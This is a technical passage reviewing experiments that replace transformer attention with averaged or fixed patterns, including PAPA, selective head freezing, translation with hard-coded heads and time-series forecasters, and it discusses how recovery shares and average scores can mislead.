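Xue and colleagues put their fixed tables into language models before training, so the rest of the network learned to work with them. Another way to test how much a model uses input-dependent attention is to train it normally, then replace each head's attention weights with their average over many texts. Since the average comes from the head itself, it should describe that head better than a hand-written pattern or a random table. The drawback is that the rest of the network has adapted to weights that vary with the input.

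### Averaging the heads of an encoder

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Michael Hassid and colleagues tried replacing attention with its average in BERT and two later encoders of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They call the method PAPA, for Probing Analysis for PLMs' Attention (a PLM is a pretrained language model).

They first run unlabelled text through the model and record each head's attention matrix. The head's constant matrix C is the plain average of its matrices from D texts:

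C = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_D) / D

Suppose a head gives the third token the weights [0.1, 0.8, 0.1] in one text and [0.3, 0.6, 0.1] in another. The average is [0.2, 0.7, 0.1], which is close to both. A head that attends to a matching word might instead have weights [0.9, 0, 0.1] in the first text and [0, 0.9, 0.1] in the second. Its average, [0.45, 0.45, 0.1], is far from both.

The matrix C then replaces the head's own weights for every input. If a text is too short to fill the input, the weights on the empty positions become zero and each row is rescaled to sum to 1.

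These encoders add marker tokens at the start and end of a text, and about 40% of RoBERTa's average matrices put most of their weight on the markers. The end marker normally comes right after the last word, so its position varies, and a constant matrix can't adjust to that. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved the end marker to the last position of the input. For tasks with two sentences, they also fixed the marker that separates the sentences at the middle of the input. These changes make the inputs somewhat better suited to constant matrices than ordinary inputs are.

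To replace only some of the heads, they first rank them. They give each head a number λ between 0 and 1 and have it use the blend λA + (1 − λ)C. Every λ starts at 0.5, and training on the task's labelled examples adjusts it. The heads with the smallest λ are the first to get constant matrices. The blend is used only for ranking, and in the test each head uses either its ordinary attention or a constant matrix. On MNLI, replacing heads in this order preserved more accuracy than replacing them in random order or by layer, and reversing the order gave the worst results.

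Hassid and colleagues run the test with a probe, a small classifier trained on the token vectors from all of the encoder's layers. They leave the encoder's weights unchanged, so only the classifier can adapt to the constant matrices.

### What the encoders lose

The six tasks were sentiment, grammatical acceptability, paraphrase detection, inference, named-entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging. Scores fell by 8% on average relative to the original model when every head used a constant matrix. When half of the heads did, most scores hardly changed and a few improved. Hassid and colleagues state that no score fell by more than 20%, but their results for the base version of RoBERTa include a 34% drop on grammatical acceptability, from 0.47 to 0.31.

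For RoBERTa, the paper also gives scores with every attention weight set to zero, which removes self-attention and provides a lower bound. Another test uses a hand-made matrix, the same for all heads, whose weights decline with distance from the current token.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Average | Distance only | No self-attention | Recovery share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |
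| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |

The recovery shares are rough because the scores have only two decimals, but the differences between tasks are large. The average matrices preserve nearly everything that self-attention contributes to tagging, where the neighbouring words usually determine the tag. On inference, they preserve only about a quarter, scoring 0.69 when a classifier can reach 0.66 without any self-attention. The recovery shares are lowest on the two tasks that compare one sentence with another, which matches the results for trained random attention.

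The distance-only matrix clearly helped only on the two tagging tasks. Hand-written patterns did much better in translation, but those models were trained with the patterns in place. RoBERTa's later layers had adapted to the mixtures its own heads produce, and one template for all heads doesn't reproduce them.

Training the matrices along with the classifier made little difference. When the matrices started as the averages, training raised the scores on inference and grammatical acceptability by 0.03 and left the others about the same. When they started as the distance-only matrix, the acceptability score stayed at 0.08. Computing the averages on MNLI sentences instead of each task's own text changed the scores by at most 0.01.

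Constant matrices hurt performance much more when the models had to guess hidden words, as they did in pretraining. The log perplexity of the three base models was about 2 with ordinary attention and rose by 1 to 1.5 with constant matrices in every head. If the logs are natural, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5.

Hassid and colleagues doubt that guessing words needs more attention than the other tasks. They suggest that the models are so specialised in their pretraining task that they adapt badly to any change. To support this, they tested ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to detect replaced words rather than guess words, and its log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But it started at 3.51, so ELECTRA was already poor at guessing words and had less of that ability to lose. The result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that predicting an exact word depends more on input-dependent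 attention than labelling a text does. Xue and colleagues' language models showed the same difference between multiple-choice accuracy and word prediction.

### Stronger models lose more

Across the six encoders (three families in two sizes), the models with the highest original scores lost the largest share of their scores. Hassid and colleagues infer that better models make more use of input-dependent attention, which may partly explain why they are better.

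RoBERTa's results show the pattern most clearly. With ordinary attention, the large version beat the base version on five of the six tasks and tied on the other. With constant matrices, it lost almost all of this advantage, beating the base version only on grammatical acceptability and doing the same or slightly worse on the other five.

That is suggestive, though depth could also explain it. The large version has 24 layers and the base version has 12, so small errors from the constant matrices can build up over twice as many layers. Six models from three families are also too few to separate the effect of quality from the effects of size and design.

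*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports a similar result in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. PAPA averages the attention weight between two positions, whatever tokens are there, while Adler and colleagues average the weight between two kinds of token, wherever they are. The averages are then rescaled to sum to 1 over the tokens in the text. If "cold" on average gives "October" a weight of 0.1 and "was" a weight of 0.3, then in a text with only those two candidates the weights become 0.25 and 0.75. They also replace each token's value with the average value for that kind of token. The result ignores word order but still depends on which words are present, so it is not a fixed positional template.

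They made this substitution in every head of models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, for the 1,000 most common tokens, which fill 65% of the positions in a text. After full training, the larger models had a lower loss with ordinary attention, but all three had a similar loss with averaged attention, so the advantage of size again depended on computation specific to the text.

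Up to about step 100 of training, the substitution changed the loss by only a few thousandths, although the loss had already fallen by more than 3. This is weak evidence about templates, because the heads had hardly begun to select anything. At initialisation, the most favoured kinds of token drew only about 1.5 times as much attention as the least favoured, compared with more than 20 times at the end. The loss added by the substitution began to rise around step 128 and rose steeply as induction heads formed, at the same number of training tokens in all three models.

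### Freezing the steadiest heads during training

PAPA tests a finished encoder, which can't adapt to the averaged attention. Li and colleagues' method, Selective Attention Freezing, also uses averages, but it replaces only some of the heads and does so halfway through training so that the rest of the model can adjust.

The model first trains with ordinary attention. At the midpoint, Li and colleagues run a few dozen sequences through it, usually 32 for the small model, and measure how much each head's weights vary. If Aₙ(i, j) is the weight that token i gives token j in sequence n, and Ā(i, j) is the average over all N sequences of length T, the head's variance score is

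s = Σₙ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aₙ(i, j) − Ā(i, j))² / ((N − 1)T²)

The lowest-scoring heads across the whole network receive fixed attention patterns. Training then resumes with those patterns frozen, but still updates the heads' value and output matrices.

The score and the choice of the average both follow from the same squared error. For any fixed pattern, the expected squared error is the head's variance plus the squared distance between the pattern and the head's average. Using the average makes that distance zero and leaves only the variance, which no fixed pattern can remove. The average therefore minimizes the expected error in the attention weights, but it doesn't necessarily minimize the language model's loss.

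A full table for 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million weights, even without the later positions that a causal mask rules out. Li and colleagues compress it into two lists, one with a number a(j) for each position and the other with a number r(i − j) for each distance:

P(i, j) = exp(a(j) + r(i − j)) / Z(i)

Z(i) is the sum of the exponentials over all positions up to i, so each row sums to 1. The two lists together contain only 8,192 numbers.

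In a three-token example, let exp(a) be 2, 1 and 1 for the three positions, so the first position is somewhat favoured. Let exp(r) be 1 for the current token, 3 for the previous token and 1 for the one before that. Multiplying the position number by the distance number gives each entry:

| Receiving token | Products | Weights after dividing by the row's sum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 × 3 = 6, 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.86, 0.14 |
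| Third | 2 × 1 = 2, 1 × 3 = 3, 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 |

This form can represent a previous-token head, by using one very large number at a distance of 1, or a head that always attends to the start of the text. It can't represent an arbitrary table, so Li and colleagues skip any head whose average it fits badly. Using the compressed form in place of the full averages changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

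### Perplexity and speed

The small model has 124 million parameters and 144 heads and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The large one has about 1 billion parameters and 512 heads and was trained on 19.7 billion tokens. The speeds in the table apply only to updates after the freeze.

| Model and context | Heads frozen | Rise in perplexity | Speed of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
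| 124M, 4K | 25% | 0.77% | 1.056× |
| 124M, 4K | 50% | 2.49% | 1.119× |
| 124M, 8K | 25% | 0.58% | 1.030× |
| 124M, 8K | 50% | 2.06% | 1.101× |
| 124M, 16K | 25% | 0.45% | 1.025× |
| 124M, 16K | 50% | 1.79% | 1.070× |
| 1B, 8K | 25% | 0.51% | 1.068× |
| 1B, 8K | 50% | 2.03% | 1.167× |

Doubling the share of frozen heads roughly triples or quadruples the penalty, so the second quarter of the heads is harder to replace than the first. The penalty shrinks as the context gets longer. By contrast, Xue and colleagues' models, which had fixed tables in every layer, fell further behind on longer texts. Here, most heads still compute ordinary attention and can retrieve information that the frozen heads can't.

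After finetuning, the 1B model with 25% of its heads frozen stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment classification and yes/no questions. A third task, with long documents, was uninformative because all the models scored close to chance.

The gain in speed is modest because a frozen head still has to mix the values of all earlier tokens, and that work grows with the square of the text length. At the measured speeds, freezing the heads saves the 1B model about 85 minutes over the second half of training, but measuring the heads and fitting the patterns takes 24 minutes. The net saving is about 2% of a 44-hour run.

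For the small model, that saving did not make up for the loss in quality. Li and colleagues trained the ordinary and frozen models for the same total time, about 188 minutes. The frozen model completed 2% more updates, but its perplexity was still 0.46% higher.

### Time to adapt

When the heads are frozen matters little as long as enough training remains. Freezing a quarter of them at any of the tested points from 25% to 60% of the way through training raised the small model's final perplexity by 0.66% to 0.72%. Freezing them at 75% raised it by 0.94%, and freezing them in a fully trained model raised it by 8.2%. After the freeze at 25%, perplexity first jumped by 2.7%, but further training removed almost three-quarters of that increase. Freezing the heads in five groups was no better than freezing them all at once.

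The small model reaches its midpoint after 1.2 billion tokens, below the 2 to 5 billion at which the Pythia models form induction heads. The 1B model reaches its midpoint after 9.8 billion, above that range. Freezing a quarter of the heads therefore seems to work both before and after induction heads form, though token counts from different training setups are only roughly comparable.

Li and colleagues also froze heads in Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, without further training. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.4 percentage points with 10% of the heads frozen, 1.8 points with 20% and 4.8 points with 30%. The largest drop was on yes/no questions, from 84.5% to 73.1% with 30% of the heads frozen.

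Hassid and colleagues could replace half of an encoder's heads with little effect, so Qwen3-4B seems much less tolerant of replacement. But the differences between the tests favour the encoders. Their method, PAPA, uses labelled examples from the task to decide which heads to keep, and trains a new classifier after the replacement. The Qwen3-4B test used the model's direct answers and chose heads using general web text.

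### Which heads vary least

In the small model, 21 to 24 of the 36 frozen heads were in the first four of its 12 layers. The choice of heads was stable within each run, since 30 or 31 of those that scored lowest a quarter of the way through training also scored lowest at the midpoint.

These are the diffuse heads that a narrow bell curve could not reproduce. They put only 19.0% of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, but that still favors recent text, since uniform weights would have put only about 2% there. The first token received just 0.02% of their weight, so they were not simply attending to the start of the text. They probably give each token a rough summary of the preceding text, with some emphasis on its recent part.

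The heads that mattered most in translation were very different, as they attended sharply to the previous token. A perfect previous-token head has no variance, so it would be frozen first. Such heads probably don't dominate the selection because small irregularities in a sharp head produce large squared errors.

Replacing a head's attention with its average can give a sharp head 50 times the squared error of a diffuse one, even when both averages misplace half of the weight. Suppose each head has one row of weights over 100 tokens. The sharp head puts all its weight on one token in half of the texts and on another token in the rest. Its average is 0.5 on each of the two tokens, so the squared error for every text is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The diffuse head spreads its weight evenly over 50 of the tokens in half of the texts and over the other 50 in the rest. Its average is 0.01 on every token,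 so the squared error for every text is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01.

A head that attends to the previous token in 90% of texts and to the first token in the other 10% is nearly a template, but its average squared error is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, which is 18 times that of the diffuse head. Gemma's apostrophe head, which attends to the previous token only under one condition, would also score badly.

This preference for diffuse heads makes sense if the goal is to preserve a head's output. When a head averages 50 values, switching to a different 50 may change the output only slightly, but when it attends to a single token, switching to another can change the output completely. If the values at different positions vary independently and with equal variance, the expected squared error in the output is proportional to the squared error in the weights. Real values are not independent, but the approximation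 explains why the score works as well as it does.

A comparison with another score supports this. Li and colleagues also ranked heads by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It gives the sharp and diffuse heads in the example the same score, ln 2. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of heads raised perplexity by 1.07% with the divergence score and 0.67% with the variance score. The divergence score did worse at every context length and freezing rate they tried. In Qwen3-4B, freezing heads at the 10% rate lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points with the divergence score, nine times as much as with the variance score.

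The choice of heads matters more than the details of the pattern. In a separate set of three runs, Li and colleagues froze randomly chosen heads at their averages, keeping the same number per layer as before. Perplexity rose by 1.28%, nearly double the 0.66% rise from freezing the heads with the lowest variance.

### Freezing compared with pruning

As in the translation experiments, a small rise in perplexity may only mean that the heads were expendable. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads. Removing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.81%, only slightly more than the 0.66% from freezing their patterns. Removing half raised it by 3.03%, compared with 2.50% from freezing.

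The recovery share of the frozen patterns is therefore about 18% at both rates. Freezing does so little harm mainly because the model can do without these heads after some further training. Removing the heads also saves more computation than freezing them, so with equal training time the pruned model had a smaller penalty (0.11%) than the frozen one (0.46%).

Li and colleagues then compared freezing with a method designed for pruning. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, normally 1, and removes the heads for which a small change in the gate affects the loss least. They started from models that had completed their normal training, and trained all versions for half as long again.

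| Model | Perplexity, equal tokens | Perplexity, equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 22.56 | 22.56 |
| Low-variance heads frozen | 22.92 | 22.90 |
| Low-variance heads removed | 23.02 | 22.95 |
| Weak-response heads removed | 22.87 | 22.80 |

Pruning by gradient did better than freezing because it selects heads by their effect on the loss, which the variance score ignores. A head can attend to something different in every text and so avoid being frozen, even though it contributes almost nothing and could be deleted without harm. A head with steady weights may be frozen even when its output is so important that small errors in its attention pattern hurt the model. In the equal-time runs, the two methods agreed on only 19 to 21 of the 36 heads.

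The comparison changes both which heads are chosen and what is done to them, so it doesn't show that deletion is better than a template for any given head. For the low-variance heads, the template was better than deletion at equal token counts. The natural fourth test would have been to freeze the heads that affect the loss least.

The order reversed in the 1B model, where freezing raised perplexity by 0.51% and gradient pruning by 0.67%. Both interventions came at the midpoint. Each had only one pretraining run, so the difference could be due to chance.

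Li and colleagues got a perplexity of 22.68 when they trained the pruned layout from the start, compared with 23.05 when they removed the same heads after normal training. This result, also from a single run, goes against Voita and colleagues' finding that pruned models do better than ones trained from scratch with only the surviving heads.

### Recall with a quarter of the heads frozen

One might expect freezing to harm associative recall, since a frozen head can't search for a matching token. Li and colleagues further trained the equal-time models from the pruning comparison on 512-token sequences with eight key–value pairs, then tested them on sequences of the same length with more pairs.

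| Pairs | Ordinary attention | Frozen | Same heads removed | Gradient pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| 32 | 47.5% | 70.8% | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| 64 | 26.2% | 54.4% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

The frozen model was far better than the ordinary one at handling more pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the frozen heads remain useful for retrieval, but they don't identify a mechanism. Having fewer adjustable heads might have kept the model from overfitting to the eight-pair layout, but removing the same heads gave only a small improvement, so this can't be the full explanation.

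The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Models with heads frozen at the midpoint of a normal training run reached 28.3% accuracy on 64 pairs (standard error 4.2 points), compared with 23.5% for ordinary attention. Accuracy on numbers of pairs not seen in training is also unstable. One ordinary model went from 47% to 62% on 32 pairs and back to 45% within 500 further updates on the same task. On longer sequences with eight pairs, the frozen model had no advantage, scoring 89.7% at 4,096 tokens compared with 90.4% for the ordinary one.

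The safer conclusion is that freezing a quarter of the heads leaves recall intact.

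## What a small loss shows about learned attention

Hard-coding all the self-attention in an English–Romanian translation model lowered its score by 0.1 BLEU, and freezing a quarter of a language model's heads raised perplexity by less than 1%. Losses this small could mean that learned attention mostly follows fixed patterns, but they could also mean that the heads were expendable, that another part of the network compensated for them, or that the test rarely depends on what the model lost.

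### Three questions

The experiments answer three different questions:

1. Variation: does a trained head's attention pattern change with the input?
2. Reliance: does a trained model get worse when its heads can no longer change their patterns?
3. Replaceability: can a model trained without such changes do the task?

The variance score of Li and colleagues measures how much attention varies, and averaging the heads of a trained encoder tests how much the encoder relies on that variation. The Gaussian heads, the trained random tables and FNet test whether fixed mixing can replace learned attention, because those models learned their tasks with fixed mixing from the start. When such a model succeeds, we learn something about the task and the rest of the network, but not what the heads of an ordinary model do.

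A translation model with Gaussian heads translates almost as well as an ordinary one, but this doesn't show that the ordinary model's heads follow fixed patterns. Voita and colleagues found a head in an ordinary translation model that attended from verbs to their objects far more reliably than attending at any fixed distance would. A model without that head may still learn to translate well some other way.

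The largest MLP-Mixer, which uses fixed mixing matrices, nearly matched a transformer on ImageNet, but a trained image transformer can still depend heavily on its own attention weights. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) trained a small image transformer on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and it classified 89.8% of the pictures correctly. When they gave all tokens equal weight in all eight layers, accuracy fell to 33.4%. It fell to 82.1% when they changed only the first four layers, and to 44.2% when they changed only the last four. Equal weights also erase any fixed position patterns the heads had, so the drop overstates how much the model relied on attention that varies from image to image.

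The third example comes from a single set of translation models. Raganato and colleagues masked the one learned head in each encoder layer of a trained English-to-German model with a six-layer decoder, and BLEU fell by 0.58. When they trained a model with a fixed pattern in place of that head, it scored 24.64, compared with 24.63 for the model with the learned head. The first model relied on its learned heads, but it would not have needed them if it had been trained without them.

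A head's attention weights can also vary without affecting its output. For example, if two tokens both have the value 5, the weights [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9] both give an output of 5.

### The recovery share and its floor

The recovery share puts a loss in proportion to what attention was contributing:

recovery share = (replacement − floor) / (full − floor)

The result depends heavily on the floor, which is the score of a model with the attention in question removed. The formula also works for perplexity, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

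The share was 98% (5.9 / 6.0) for the Gaussian heads on English–Romanian and about 66% (0.76 / 1.15) for the hand-written patterns on English–German.

The 98% for bell curves and the 66% for hand-written patterns are measured from different floors, so they do not show that bell curves are better templates. The English–Romanian floor has no self-attention in the encoder or decoder, so the 98% covers everything that self-attention contributes. The English–German floor keeps a learned head in every encoder layer and all of the decoder's self-attention, so the 66% covers only the small gain from seven more encoder heads. If a model with no encoder self-attention had scored 20 BLEU, an illustrative figure, using it as the floor would have given the hand-written patterns a recovery share of 92%.

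The small denominator also makes the second figure unreliable. Raganato and colleagues checked their main results with a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the test sentences to see whether a difference persists. Drops of 0.48 BLEU or more below the fully learned model were all statistically significant, and drops of 0.44 or less were not. The drop from 25.02 to 24.63 is 0.39, so it could be due to chance. If the true drop were within 0.45 points of the measured one, the recovery share could be anything from 27% to 105%. The same margin on English–Romanian would give a range of 91% to 106%. Retraining the models would add variation that the bootstrap test doesn't measure.

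The other six-layer models in the same paper vary about as much as this suggests. The table gives recovery shares for the token-based patterns and the variant that counts whole words.

| Direction and training pairs | Eight learned heads | One learned head | Token patterns | Share | Word patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2.9M | 25.02 | 23.87 | 24.63 | 66% | 24.85 | 85% |
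| German–English, 2.9M | 30.99 | 30.17 | 30.61 | 54% | 30.69 | 63% |
| English–German, 11.5M | 26.75 | 26.26 | 26.52 | 53% | 26.92 | 135% |
| German–English, 11.5M | 34.10 | 32.91 | 33.50 | 50% | 33.17 | 22% |

The range from 22% to 135% is mostly noise, but all eight shares are above zero, so the patterns probably help. On the larger dataset, German-to-English translation lost 0.60 BLEU with one set of patterns and 0.93 with the other. These losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that results do not degrade when data is abundant.

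A percentage drop can also make a loss look too small if it is reported without a floor, which here is the model's score with no self-attention. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* reports that its encoders lost 8% on average when every head used its average attention matrix. For the base version of RoBERTa, the average drop over the six tasks works out at about 9%, compared with about 26% when self-attention is removed altogether. The constant matrices therefore caused roughly a third of the loss that removing self-attention did.

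### What the rest of the network takes over

You and colleagues suspected that the feed-forward networks were making up for the missing learned attention, so they trained English–Romanian models without them. With four layers in both the encoder and the decoder, the ordinary model lost 1.8 BLEU and the Gaussian model lost 3.2. They conclude that feed-forward networks matter more when self-attention is hard-coded and can recover the performance that would otherwise be lost. They also suggest that hard-coding cross-attention fails because the decoder's feed-forward networks can't compensate for hard-coding both kinds of attention at once.

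The extra 1.4 points fit that explanation, but the Gaussian model may have suffered because it lost its non-linear steps rather than a substitute for routing. Mixing with fixed weights is linear, so an encoder with Gaussian heads and no feed-forward networks has almost no non-linear computation left, while the ordinary encoder still has a softmax in every head. In either case, the full Gaussian model's near-perfect score comes from the fixed heads and the feed-forward networks together.

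Cross-attention also helps keep the loss small. Masking the learned encoder head lowered the score of Raganato and colleagues' English-to-German model by 2.22 BLEU with a one-layer decoder and by 0.58 with a six-layer one. For German-to-English, the drops were 4.05 and 0.78. This supports the earlier explanation that a deeper decoder's cross-attention can make up for what the encoder lacks.

Stacking layers lets even a narrow attention pattern reach distant words. Weiqiu You and colleagues mention this in connection with their finding that the BLEU loss stayed roughly constant as sentences got longer. Chaining bell curves produces another bell curve, whose centre and variance are the sums of the individual ones. If information passes through six layers, each with a head centred on the previous token and a standard deviation of 1, the combined curve is centred six places back with a standard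 deviation of √6, or about 2.4. It gives a token ten places back a weight of about 0.04, while a single such head would give it practically nothing.

(This leaves out the value matrices, the feed-forward networks and the residual connections, so it shows only how far the fixed weights themselves can carry information.)

The English sentences in this dataset average about 27 tokens, so a six-layer encoder can cover a large part of a typical sentence, but reaching a word is not the same as selecting it. On the same route, every token from three to nine places back gets more weight than the one at ten, in every sentence. If the subject of a verb is ten words away, information about it arrives mixed with larger amounts of information about the words in between. The agreement test by You and colleagues is consistent with this, as the Gaussian model fell further behind as the distance between subject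 and verb grew.

### Forecasting without attention

Liang and colleagues found an extreme case of a small loss in transformers that forecast time series such as weather readings, electricity use and traffic. One of these transformers, PatchTST, cuts a series into short stretches and treats each as a token. They trained versions of PatchTST in which the attention weights were all zero, equal for all tokens, or set by a learned table that is the same for every input, and another in which each token attended only to itself. On most datasets, none of these changes made much difference.

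The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better. Timer is a larger forecasting model pretrained on many series. ETTh1 is a standard forecasting benchmark.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary attention | Equal weights | No self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.384 |
| PatchTST, weather | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| Timer, electricity | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.154 |
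| Timer, traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.394 |

PatchTST did best with no self-attention, so a recovery share has no meaning here because there is no gap to recover. Neither equal weights nor learned attention helped, so the match between them can't show that a template can do what attention does. Any replacement will pass this comparison on a task that needs no mixing in the attention layers.

PatchTST can work without attention partly because its last step joins all the token vectors and passes them through one learned linear layer. With attention removed, that layer still combines the tokens, using the same position-based weights for every series.

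Removing self-attention from Timer raised its error by 16% on electricity and 13% on traffic. Using equal weights instead recovered 90% and 82% of those losses, so the simplest template, a plain average, provided most of what attention contributed to these forecasts.

The finding of "little change" has exceptions in Lag-Llama, another pretrained forecaster. On exchange rates, removing self-attention nearly quadrupled the error, from 0.015 to 0.059, while equal weights raised it only to 0.019. On solar power, equal weights raised the error from 0.381 to 0.489, while removing self-attention barely changed it. Evidence is also missing for iTransformer, one of the two main models, which treats each variable as a token. Liang and colleagues' detailed results for it are identical to those for PatchTST, presumably because of a copying error.

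An experiment by Liang and colleagues raises further doubts about the models with learned attention in these comparisons. They built an artificial series with a pulse every 80 steps, in which each pulse's height depended on the height of the one before. To predict the next pulse, a model has to find the latest one in the input. PatchTST attended almost equally to stretches with and without a pulse, and it often predicted the wrong height. Its learned attention failed to select the relevant token on a task designed to require that selection. Replacing such heads is bound to reduce performance only slightly, as it did with undertrained heads in low-resource translation.

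### What an average score can hide

An average score counts each ability according to how often the test calls for it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) shows how little a rare ability can weigh. In a sample of 16 million tokens, only 1.7% were cases of associative recall. On those tokens, models with a memory of fixed size had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than models with softmax attention, which corresponds to 13% to 25% higher perplexity. Spread over all tokens, the difference comes to only 0.002 to 0.004, or 0.2% to 0.4% in perplexity. (Arora and colleagues counted 6.4% of tokens as recall, so the figure depends on the definition and the data.)

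Those models still mix tokens in a way that depends on the input, so the numbers don't measure what a fixed table loses. They do show that a small rise in average perplexity can come from a large loss on a few tokens. Freezing a quarter of the heads in a 1-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity by 0.51%, or about 0.005 in loss. If all of that increase had fallen on 1.7% of the tokens, the perplexity of those tokens would have gone up by about 35%. Li and colleagues' separate recall tests on their smaller model make that unlikely.

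The choice of measure can change the verdict on a single model. In the language model of Xue and colleagues whose queries and keys came from one fixed text, the recovery share runs from 6% to 96%:

| Measure | No mixing | Fixed text | Ordinary attention | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 993.5 | 79.1 | 38.1 | 96% |
| WikiText loss (natural log of perplexity) | 6.90 | 4.37 | 3.64 | 78% |
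| Average accuracy, seven tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 84% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 0.0% | 1.4% | 22.9% | 6% |

The first two rows describe the same predictions. Perplexity makes the replacement look better because the floor is so high that roughly doubling from 38 to 79 seems small in comparison. Loss is the fairer basis for comparison because training minimises it.

The 84% recovery share is also too high, because one of the seven tasks is BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.2% on it. The model with no mixing scored 37.8%, exactly the frequency of the less common answer, so it apparently gave that answer every time. The fixed-text model scored 59.0% and the ordinary model 56.6%, both below 62.2%. Yet the fixed-text model's 21-point lead over the model with no mixing on BoolQ accounts for 3 points of its 10-point lead in the seven-task average.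 Without BoolQ, the recovery share falls to about 76%.

In mixed models too, good overall scores can hide a large loss on one test. When Xue and colleagues used the fixed text only in alternate layers, the model's average accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, and its perplexity on WikiText was only 1% higher. But its perplexity on the final words of LAMBADA passages was 355, compared with 134 for the ordinary model. A model with no mixing in the alternate layers did better than the fixed-text model, with a perplexity of 229.

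A small loss in BLEU can also mask lower accuracy on many types of error. The Gaussian model lost only 0.5 BLEU on the large English–German task, but its accuracy fell in 10 of the 13 error categories of LingEval97 and improved in the other three.

Raganato and colleagues' fixed model translated ambiguous words about as well as the fully learned model, even though these words are an obvious place for hand-written encoder patterns to cause errors that BLEU can miss. With six decoder layers, the fixed model chose the right translation slightly more often, at 83.4% against 83.1% on one test suite and 77.2% against 76.1% on the other. With a single decoder layer, it was slightly worse, at 79.3% against 80.4% and 73.4% against 74.1%. Its small BLEU loss with the deeper decoder therefore does not seem to come from ambiguous words.

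### The case that much of attention is template routing

Trained attention heads often look like templates. According to *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, about 90% of RoBERTa's averaged attention matrices have a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. Yi Tay's trained random tables developed a similar local window in language modelling.

Averaged matrices are weaker evidence than they seem, because averaging removes variation between texts. Suppose a head always attends to a matching word. That word is the previous token in 40% of texts, and in the rest it is equally likely to be at any of twelve more distant positions. The averaged matrix gives the previous token a weight of 0.40 and each of the other positions 0.05. The head therefore looks as if it attends mainly to the previous token, even though it attends elsewhere in most texts.

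Other summary statistics have the same limitation. Xue and colleagues compared their models by how concentrated the attention was, how much the heads differed, and how much weight went to nearby tokens and to the first token. The fixed-text model was one of the two variants most similar to the ordinary model, yet it did very poorly on LAMBADA.

A better argument for templates comes from models that also have ordinary attention. In Xue and colleagues' mixed model, fixed-text tables in half of the layers had a recovery share of about 95% on WikiText perplexity, measured against a demanding floor that already had twelve ordinary layers. If this argument is right, the heads mostly move context that a word needs in every text, and a few content-based layers are enough for everything else.

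Xue and colleagues also removed the simplified layers from trained mixed models, which raised perplexity into the tens of thousands or higher. Removing layers that had never mixed any tokens did just as much damage, so this result doesn't strengthen the argument. The models depended on those layers as a whole, including their feed-forward networks.

The 95% figure is evidence about average prediction. On LAMBADA, however, the fixed-text tables did not improve the mixed model's accuracy, and the random-vector tables improved it by only about a point.

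### The case against

Models that use only templates for attention keep some abilities almost intact and lose others nearly completely. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, for instance, MixiT matched the ordinary transformer on restaurant reviews but failed at retrieval. If attention were mostly template routing, we would expect these models to be somewhat worse at everything.

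Recall is rare in ordinary text, as the 1.7% shows, but even a few errors, such as matching a name to the wrong person, can ruin a summary or an answer. Longer texts also give a model more to recall, so the frequency in a general sample understates the need for recall in long documents.

A second argument is that better models seem to get more of their advantage from variation. The results for the two sizes of RoBERTa allow a direct comparison of recovery shares:

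| Task | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 100% | 83% |
| Named entities | 91% | 89% |
| Sentiment | 64% | 33% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 58% | 57% |
| Paraphrases | 40% | 14% |
| Inference | 25% | 13% |

Without self-attention, the two models have nearly identical scores, 0.66 on inference and 0.57 on named entities, so these scores don't explain the large model's lower shares.

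This argument is weakened by the rounding of scores to two decimals, which makes a share such as 14% depend on just 0.01 points. The large encoder's greater depth could also explain part of the difference. Hassid and colleagues point out that an average is not necessarily the best constant matrix, so a better one might lose less. Training the matrices along with the classifier raised the large model's score on inference from 0.68 to 0.73, but the model still recovered only 47% of self-attention's contribution there.

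The two sides disagree partly about what to count. Templates look like most of attention if we count heads or the average loss they reduce, but like the easier part if we count the abilities that disappear without input-dependent weights. Neither count is wrong, but nearly all the experiments that support the first one leave some learned attention in the decoder's cross-attention or in other layers and heads, which can do the matching.
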